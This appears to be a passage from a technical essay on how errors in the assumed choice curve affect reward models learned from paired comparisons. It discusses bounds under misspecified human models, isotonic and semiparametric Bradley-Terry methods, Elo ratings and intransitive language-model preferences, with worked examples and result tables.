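A developer who keeps the reward model might hope that a nearly correct link gives nearly correct rewards. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether this holds for rewards learned from demonstrations, where the learner infers what a person wants from how they act. A paired comparison is a special case in which the situation is a pair of items and the action is choosing one.

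Their first theorem is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions and any data set, there is a human who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters. The recorded actions are also this person's most likely ones, so the error does not come from an unlucky sample.

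The proof raises the probability of the recorded actions inside extremely narrow intervals. In the paper's example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ close to 1 means high numbers are rewarded. The person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, but only when θ is close to 0. After one recorded action at 1, the fitted θ is about 1, although the true θ is about 0. Because the interval is so narrow, the logistic model and the person's actual choice model assign nearly the same probability to all other actions.

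A choice between two items leaves no room for this trick, since there are only two actions and no narrow interval to hide in. Hong and colleagues themselves consider their construction unlikely in practice, and their second theorem gives conditions that exclude it. It requires the logarithm of the probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Then

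E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π*‖π̃)],

where θ̃ and θ* are the inferred and true parameters, and D is the divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the assumed model π̃. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the error in the human model.

A smooth error in the link meets this condition only if the score gaps are bounded. The logistic model's curvature with respect to a score gap is the slope of the logistic curve, which shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so no positive c works for all gaps. With several features, a single comparison provides curvature only along its own feature difference, so the condition can hold only on average over many comparisons. That is enough because the proof uses the average loss.

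Hong and colleagues require the same log-concavity of the person's true choice curve, and heavy-tailed links violate it. Under a Cauchy curve, the log-probability of choosing the lower-reward item becomes convex once the reward gap exceeds 0.43. With 10% random answers added to a logistic curve, this happens at a gap of about 1.5.

For a logistic fit with unlimited data, however, the true curve does not need to be concave. The average loss is a fixed entropy plus a divergence that can't be negative, so at the true parameters it exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence D. If the loss has curvature of at least c, it also exceeds its minimum there by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Combining the two inequalities gives the bound from the curvature of the fitted model alone.

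We can apply this to two items with probit choices, taking 1.70 times the latent gap as the correct fitted gap. Here c is the smallest curvature between the correct gap and the fitted gap.

| Latent gap | Divergence D | Smallest curvature c | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error in the fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
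| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0000003 | 37 | 6.6 |

At a gap of 1, the bound is tight and the error in the score is negligible. At a gap of 5, the assumed model is closer to the person's behaviour than at a gap of 3, but the error in the score is more than four times as large. As the gap grows further, the divergence between the model and the behaviour goes to zero while the error in the score grows without limit. So if people compare only very unequal items, an ordinary probit curve can produce large reward errors from a tiny error in probabilities, even without an adversary.

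At a latent gap of 5, the worse item wins only once in about 3.5 million comparisons. Real data would therefore contain no upsets, and the fitted gap would depend mostly on regularisation and on how the network generalises. Moderate gaps between similar items avoid this problem because they keep the curvature high.

The theorem also measures parameter error, which is different from harm to a policy. A harmless change of scale counts as an error, and a small error can still matter because some environments magnify small disagreements between the inferred reward and the true one. That is why Hong and colleagues bound the parameter error instead of the policy's performance.

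Their experiments are somewhat reassuring about errors other than a wrong link. They simulated demonstrators who misjudged how the world works or cared too little about the future, and also used data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, the reward error fell as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's behaviour. But each task had only one unknown number to infer, either the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. With one number, a wrong model cannot distort the relative importance of different features, which was the more serious error in the previous section's regressions.

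Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a much less reassuring pattern when the assumed model was of the wrong type. Their learner assumed a *noisily rational* person, who takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions, this is the logistic link. When the simulated person was systematically biased, inference under this assumption could be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward, this learner infers that they value it almost as much as a large distant one.

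In many of their simulations, knowing the type of bias was enough to beat the noisily rational model, even with the wrong strength. This doesn't fully hold for links, because too large an allowance for random answers can be worse than none. Suppose 5% of answers are random, the rest are logistic, and two items differ in reward by 3. A fit with no allowance gives a difference of 2.59, while a fit that allows for 10% random answers gives 3.78.

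## Learning the curve from the data: sports results and language-model preferences

Correcting a logistic fit for random answers, or for any other departure from the logistic curve, works only if the developer has picked roughly the right correction. The developer can instead learn the curve from the comparisons, together with the scores. How much can be learned about the curve this way depends mainly on the number of items.

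### What win rates can reveal

Suppose we know every win rate exactly, but know only that the link is symmetric and increasing. A higher win rate then means a larger gap between scores, so the win rates determine the order of the gaps by size and nothing else. Any scores whose gaps come in that order fit the data perfectly, because we can always draw an increasing curve through the points.

In the earlier example of three answers, people prefer the middle to the bottom 70% of the time, the top to the middle 80%, and the top to the bottom 90%. The middle answer must be closer to the bottom one than to the top. If we set the bottom at 0 and the top at 3, the middle could be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

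We can add a fourth answer that the top one also beats 70% of the time. The gap between the top and new answers must equal the gap between the middle and bottom ones, so if the middle is at x, the new answer is at 3 − x. If people prefer the new answer to the middle one 60% of the time, the gap between those two, 3 − 2x, must be smaller than x, so x is between 1 and 1.5. If they preferred it 70% of the time, the four answers would be evenly spaced and x would be exactly 1.

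Each additional item adds more constraints of this kind. When the items fill the whole range densely, only one set of scores satisfies them all, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Plotting the win rates against the score gaps then gives the link function, up to the largest gap in the data.

With four items, the choice rates can also rule out every rising curve at once. If uᵢ − uⱼ is larger than uₖ − uₗ, then uᵢ − uₖ is larger than uⱼ − uₗ. So under any rising curve, if i beats j more often than k beats l, i must also beat k more often than j beats l. The triple test for a probit curve checks only one candidate curve at a time.

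Win rates measured from data are estimates, and these arguments depend on small differences between them. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from a 69% one takes about 33,000 comparisons of each pair. A practical method therefore has to pool evidence from many pairs.

### Refitting the scores and the curve in turn

In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Ryoya Yamasaki does this by alternating between the scores and the curve:

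1. Fit the scores with the logistic curve, minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed win rates.
2. Sort the pairs by fitted gap and fit a new curve that never falls.
3. Keep this curve fixed and adjust the scores to reduce the error.
4. Go back to the second step, and use cross-validation to decide when to stop.

The second step uses *pooling adjacent violators*. Suppose that five pairs, in order of fitted gap, have observed win rates of 55%, 70%, 62%, 64% and 85%. The curve cannot decrease, so the algorithm replaces 70% and 62% with their average, 66%. That is higher than the next rate, 64%, so it averages all three to get 65.3%. The result is 55%, then 65.3% three times, then 85%, which is the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest squared error. The algorithm joins these values with straight lines. It also enters each pair in both orders, which keeps the curve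 symmetric.

No adjustment raises the training error, but the procedure may settle on scores that are not the best possible. Running too many rounds also overfits the training pairs, so Yamasaki chooses the number of rounds by 10-fold cross-validation, which fits the model ten times, each time to nine tenths of the training pairs, and tests it on the remaining tenth.

The learned curve can have flat stretches. If it is flat around zero, the model predicts a tie between two items whose scores differ slightly, so Yamasaki ranks items by their average predicted win rate rather than by their scores. The curve can also reach 0 or 1. A single upset then has an infinite logistic loss, so the main experiments use squared error. Reward-model training normally uses the logistic loss, so a developer using this method would have to keep the curve away from 0 and 1, for example by allowing for random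 answers.

### A better curve, less overfitting or more ties

Yamasaki simulated 25 to 400 players whose match results followed the Cauchy curve. Each pair met 1, 5 or 25 times. Yamasaki trained the method on 10% to 90% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. The learned curve reduced prediction error in many of these settings, with both scarce and plentiful data.

To find out why, Yamasaki repeated the simulations with logistic choices, for which the ordinary model is correct. The learned curve still helped when there were few players, few matches and few training pairs, even though there was no wrong link to correct. With so little data, the ordinary fit gives extreme scores to players who happen to have won or lost nearly all their matches, and the learned curve makes the resulting predictions less extreme. With many players or matches, the gain disappeared for logistic choices but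 remained for Cauchy choices, so the remaining gain comes from a better curve.

Fitting a logistic curve to choices that are not logistic adds little error here. Yamasaki's players have normally distributed strengths, so nearly all the gaps between them are below 3, where the logistic and true curves are fairly close. The best logistic fit misses the true probabilities by at most 2.5 percentage points (root mean square), which adds no more than 0.0006 to the squared error. Chance alone contributes about 0.185 when each pair meets once, 0.037 when it meets five times and 0.007 when it meets 25 times.

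The ranking improved in most cases under both kinds of choices, which suggests that the improvement comes from ties. Yamasaki measures ranking quality with Kendall's τ, which is based on the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order. A model that orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly has a τ of 0.20. If it instead treats 20 pairs it was guessing on, ten right and ten wrong, as ties, the usual correction for ties raises τ to 0.22. Using ties this way may be sensible for presenting a leaderboard, but it adds no information about the order.

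The version that most often did best refitted the curve once and kept the scores from the logistic fit. This improves the predicted probabilities but doesn't change the gaps between scores, so an optimiser using those scores would still have the same distorted rewards. Refitting the scores as well helped most when there were many players and many matches, or very little data.

The sports results show a similar pattern. Yamasaki used one season each of Premier League football (20 teams, 380 matches), Major League Baseball (30 teams, 2,430 games) and men's professional tennis (457 players, 2,944 matches). The table gives the squared error on pairs the model had not seen, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

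| Share of pairs used for training | Football, logistic | Football, learned curve | Baseball, logistic | Baseball, learned curve | Tennis, logistic | Tennis, learned curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2186 | 0.2125 | 0.1407 | 0.1359 | 0.4267 | 0.4141 |
| 70% | 0.0932 | 0.0942 | 0.0654 | 0.0657 | 0.2673 | 0.2628 |
| 90% | 0.0881 | 0.0889 | 0.0641 | 0.0643 | 0.2543 | 0.2529 |

In football and baseball, the learned curve helped only when training data were very scarce. In tennis, it helped more widely. Yamasaki suggests that a wrong link might be the reason but notes that this is hard to verify.

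Overfitting seems a likelier explanation. Always predicting 50% gives a squared error of at most 0.25, and both models did worse than that in every tennis result in the table. Only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players met, so the average player had 11 opponents. When 30% of the pairs were used for training, the average player had about three opponents in the training data, and the learned curve gave its largest improvement, reducing the error from 0.4015 to 0.3396.

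### Estimating scores without the curve

If the goal is the scores and not the probabilities, there are ways to avoid estimating the curve at all. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, do it with a measurable quantity that works like a handicap. In their model, item i beats item j when

uᵢ − uⱼ + x > ε,

where x is the handicap and ε is noise with an unknown distribution. The model can include other measured influences too, such as home advantage. Measuring scores in units of the handicap fixes the scale.

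For each comparison, they compute

Y = (a − b) / f(x),

where a is 1 if item i won and 0 otherwise, b is 1 if the handicap was positive and 0 otherwise, and f is the probability density of the handicap. The average of Y is the gap between the two items. To see why, suppose that the gap is 1 and there is no noise. Item i then wins whenever x is above −1, so a and b differ only when x is between −1 and 0. Averaging over handicaps multiplies each Y by f(x), which cancels the division and leaves the length of that interval, 1. With noise, the length is 1 − ε instead, and the noise averages to zero. Ordinary least squares on the values of Y then gives the scores, whatever the link.

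The handicap must vary continuously and be able to reverse any result. Song and colleagues give an example in which the handicap x is positive or negative, with a magnitude always between 2 and 5, and the noise is between −1 and 1. With a gap of 1, the handicap decides every match. A gap of 0.5 would produce the same results, so the two gaps cannot be distinguished from the data. They can be distinguished if x can take any value between −5 and 5. The noise must also be independent of the handicap and average zero.

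Under these conditions, Song and colleagues prove that the errors in all the scores shrink to zero as the number of items grows, even if each pair meets only once, and that the usual confidence intervals become valid. In their simulation with 51 items, normal noise and one comparison per pair, the true scores ran from 0 to 0.78 and each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.35. With 101 items, the standard deviation was about 0.28. A probit fit, which assumes the correct curve here, would have had standard deviations of roughly 0.29 with 51 items and 0.20 with 101. Not knowing the curve therefore loses about as much precision as discarding a third to a half of the comparisons. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of items.

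The main obstacle for reward models is finding a suitable handicap. Home advantage is unsuitable because a team is either at home or away, with nothing in between, and comparisons of chatbot answers have no obvious equivalent. A laboratory could attach a small payment to one of the answers, but it would have to assume that doubling the payment doubles its value to people.

The *maximum score* estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975, needs no handicap and makes even weaker assumptions about noise. It scores each item by a weighted sum of its features and picks the weights that predict the most recorded choices correctly. Like the sign-only policy updates, it uses only the direction of each predicted gap. It assumes that the better item wins more than half the time for every combination of features, but the amount of noise can vary from pair to pair.

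This protects it against the unequal noise that made the logistic fit rank B above the better but noisier A. By the same principle, we would choose the correct order A, B, C, which agrees with 70.0% of choices, over B, A, C, which agrees with 68.3%. A learned curve would not have helped in that example, because no single curve describes those choices.

Lopsided comparisons give maximum score almost no information. If every pair of answers differs in only one of the two features with weights of 1.2 and 1, any two positive weights agree with the same number of choices, so maximum score can't estimate their ratio. Placing the ratio between 1.1 and 1.3 requires people to compare one unit of the first feature with 1.1 units of the second, and then with 1.3 units. The latent gap in both cases is 0.1, so under a probit link the better answer wins only 54% of the time, and it takes about 1,200 comparisons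 of each kind to establish which answer is better. The error of maximum score shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. A logistic fit needs four times as much, though it may be converging to the wrong weights. Joel Horowitz published a smoothed version of maximum score in 1992 that needs less data if the underlying probabilities vary smoothly.

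A leaderboard may not need latent scores, because it can rank models by average win rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* uses a machine-learning model or an automated judge to predict the choice probabilities for each prompt, then uses human votes to remove the predictor's bias. The confidence intervals do not depend on any link function. The method requires every pair of models to have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt.

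### Why Elo ratings predict well with a wrong model

Chess federations, video games and chatbot leaderboards have all used *Elo ratings*, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. Each player has a rating, and the logistic curve turns the difference between two ratings into a predicted result. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a fixed step times the prediction error. If the step is 0.1 and the favourite had a 75% chance of winning, a win for the favourite changes each rating by 0.025 and a loss changes each by 0.075.

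Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested whether a Bradley–Terry model with fixed scores could have produced the results in eight data sets, including online chess and Go, professional tennis and votes on Chatbot Arena. They randomised the order of the players, split each data set in half, and estimated scores from one half. They then checked whether adding those scores as extra predictors improved a Bradley–Terry fit to the other half. If the model were correct, any improvement would be due to chance. The test rejected the model for all eight data sets, with p-values of 0.001 or less.

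These rejections are hard to interpret. For each game, the test uses the two players' scores from the first half of the data as extra predictors. The difference between the scores cannot improve the fit, because a Bradley–Terry model can already reproduce it by adjusting its own scores. Their sum cannot help predict whether the first player wins, because a coin toss decides the order and the sum is the same either way. A complete fit should therefore show almost no improvement even if the link is wrong. Yet the test statistic for Go, with 426,000 players, was about 193,000. One possible cause is that the software did not fit all those players' scores fully, in which case scores from the first half would help even if the model were correct. For Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, the test did not reject the model with these predictors, and Tang and colleagues rejected it only after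 constructing others.

Even a sound rejection could result from changes in skill rather than from the link. Tang and colleagues report that players' skills change in these records. Suppose that B and C have fixed scores of 0 and −1, while A plays half of the games at a score of 2.5 and half at −0.5. Every game follows the logistic curve. Over the whole record, A beats B 65.1% of the time and C 79.7%, and B beats C 73.1%. The log-odds are 0.62 for A against B and 1.00 for B against C, which add up to 1.62, but the log-odds for A against C are only 1.37. The record fails the triple test in the same direction as it would with a heavy-tailed link. Separate fits to A's strong and weak periods would each pass.

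The statistical test does not show how much of the misfit in the eight data sets comes from each cause. Tang and colleagues cite a cleaner case, a 2018 study by Oliveira, Ailon and Davidov, which found that the Bradley–Terry model did not fit matches between about 200 chess programs well. Programs presumably don't improve between matches, so changing skill is unlikely to explain that misfit. The texts in reward-model data don't change either, although the people judging them may.

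Tang and colleagues then measured how well different rating systems predict the next game. Glicko and TrueSkill give each player one score and track how uncertain it is. Glicko uses the logistic curve and TrueSkill uses the probit curve. Elo2k gives each player several numbers, so it can represent cyclic results. The pairwise method uses each pair's past win rate. The table shows the average logistic loss for five of the data sets. Guessing 50% every time would give a loss of 0.693.

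| Data | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

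Elo beat Elo2k on five of the eight data sets and lost on Go, chess and Hearthstone. TrueSkill, which also gives each player one score, did better than Elo2k on chess and Go, so the ability to represent cycles was probably not why Elo2k beat Elo there. But on Hearthstone, where the 27 "players" are types of card deck, the two methods that can represent cycles did best.

Tang and colleagues explain Elo's success by splitting the total loss into two parts. The first is the loss of the best fixed model of that type, chosen with hindsight, and a wrong link increases this part. The second is the *regret*, the extra loss from learning the scores along the way. Elo's updates are a form of gradient descent, and a general theorem limits its average regret to a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games, even if the model is wrong and skills change. Richer models have a smaller first part but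 usually more regret. In tennis, for example, the pairwise method would have to learn 26 million win rates from 190,000 games.

Simulations support this explanation. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, or about 200 games each, Elo did well. With the same number of games among 100 players, or about 2,000 each, richer models could outperform Elo when choices did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the players' strengths also changed and the matches were not random, Elo2k became much worse while Elo still did reasonably well.

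These results measure how well the ratings predict the next game, not how accurate the score gaps are. Most rating systems match players of similar strength, and such games provide little evidence about errors at large gaps.

### Choices that no curve can fit

All the methods that learn a curve assume that each item has one score. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared 50 items in every possible pair, for four questions: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the prompt wording, showed each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly.

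Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which holds under any symmetric rising link. It means that if A is the best of three items and C the worst, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. For every three items, ordered by average win rate, they computed how far the A–C rate fell short of the larger of the other two, and averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how much shortfall chance alone produces, they fitted a rising curve to the win rates by pooling adjacent violators, as in the isotonic Bradley–Terry model, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it.

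The shortfall was larger than chance would explain for nearly every combination of model and question. It persisted when the prompt wording and item order were fixed, so neither caused it. The median excess across these fixed conditions ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. By comparison, a logistic fit to the simulated Cauchy players was off by at most 2.5 points.

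The simulated curve uses the gap in average win rate in place of the gap in scores, which Chawla and colleagues justify only for closely spaced scores. This could make the estimate of chance somewhat wrong, but it probably doesn't explain an excess of several points. The test also checks only triples, so it can miss failures that appear only with four items.

A failed test doesn't rule out one score per item, because unequal noise breaks the same rule. But unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the item with the higher score still wins more than half the time. The paper reports at least one such cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

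Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices mix several rankings. Suppose 60% of a model's answers follow the ranking A, B, C and 40% follow B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C 60% of the time. Because A usually beats B, a rising curve with one score per item would need A to beat C at least as often as B does. The rising curve with the smallest squared error predicts that A beats B 50% of the time and gets the other two rates right. More data would not remove this 10-point error, and the fitted model would no longer show that most answers favour A over B.

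They therefore fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own rate of random answers, and tested it on held-out pairs. They compared it with a single Bradley–Terry model with random answers, which corrects only the link. The mixture predicted as well as or better than the single models in most cases. It improved predictions most on the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

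The extra rankings do not always reflect differences in values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Triples involving Denver broke the transitivity rule more than twice as often as average. Correlated noise could also produce patterns like these, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish such noise from several rankings.

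When a developer trains a reward model on another model's judgements, a better curve can therefore correct only part of the error. The same may be true of human judgements. The mixture fitted to the human answers to the car dilemmas contained three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to favour children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to favour doctors and executives over them. A single reward fitted to these answers would average the two, whatever the curve.
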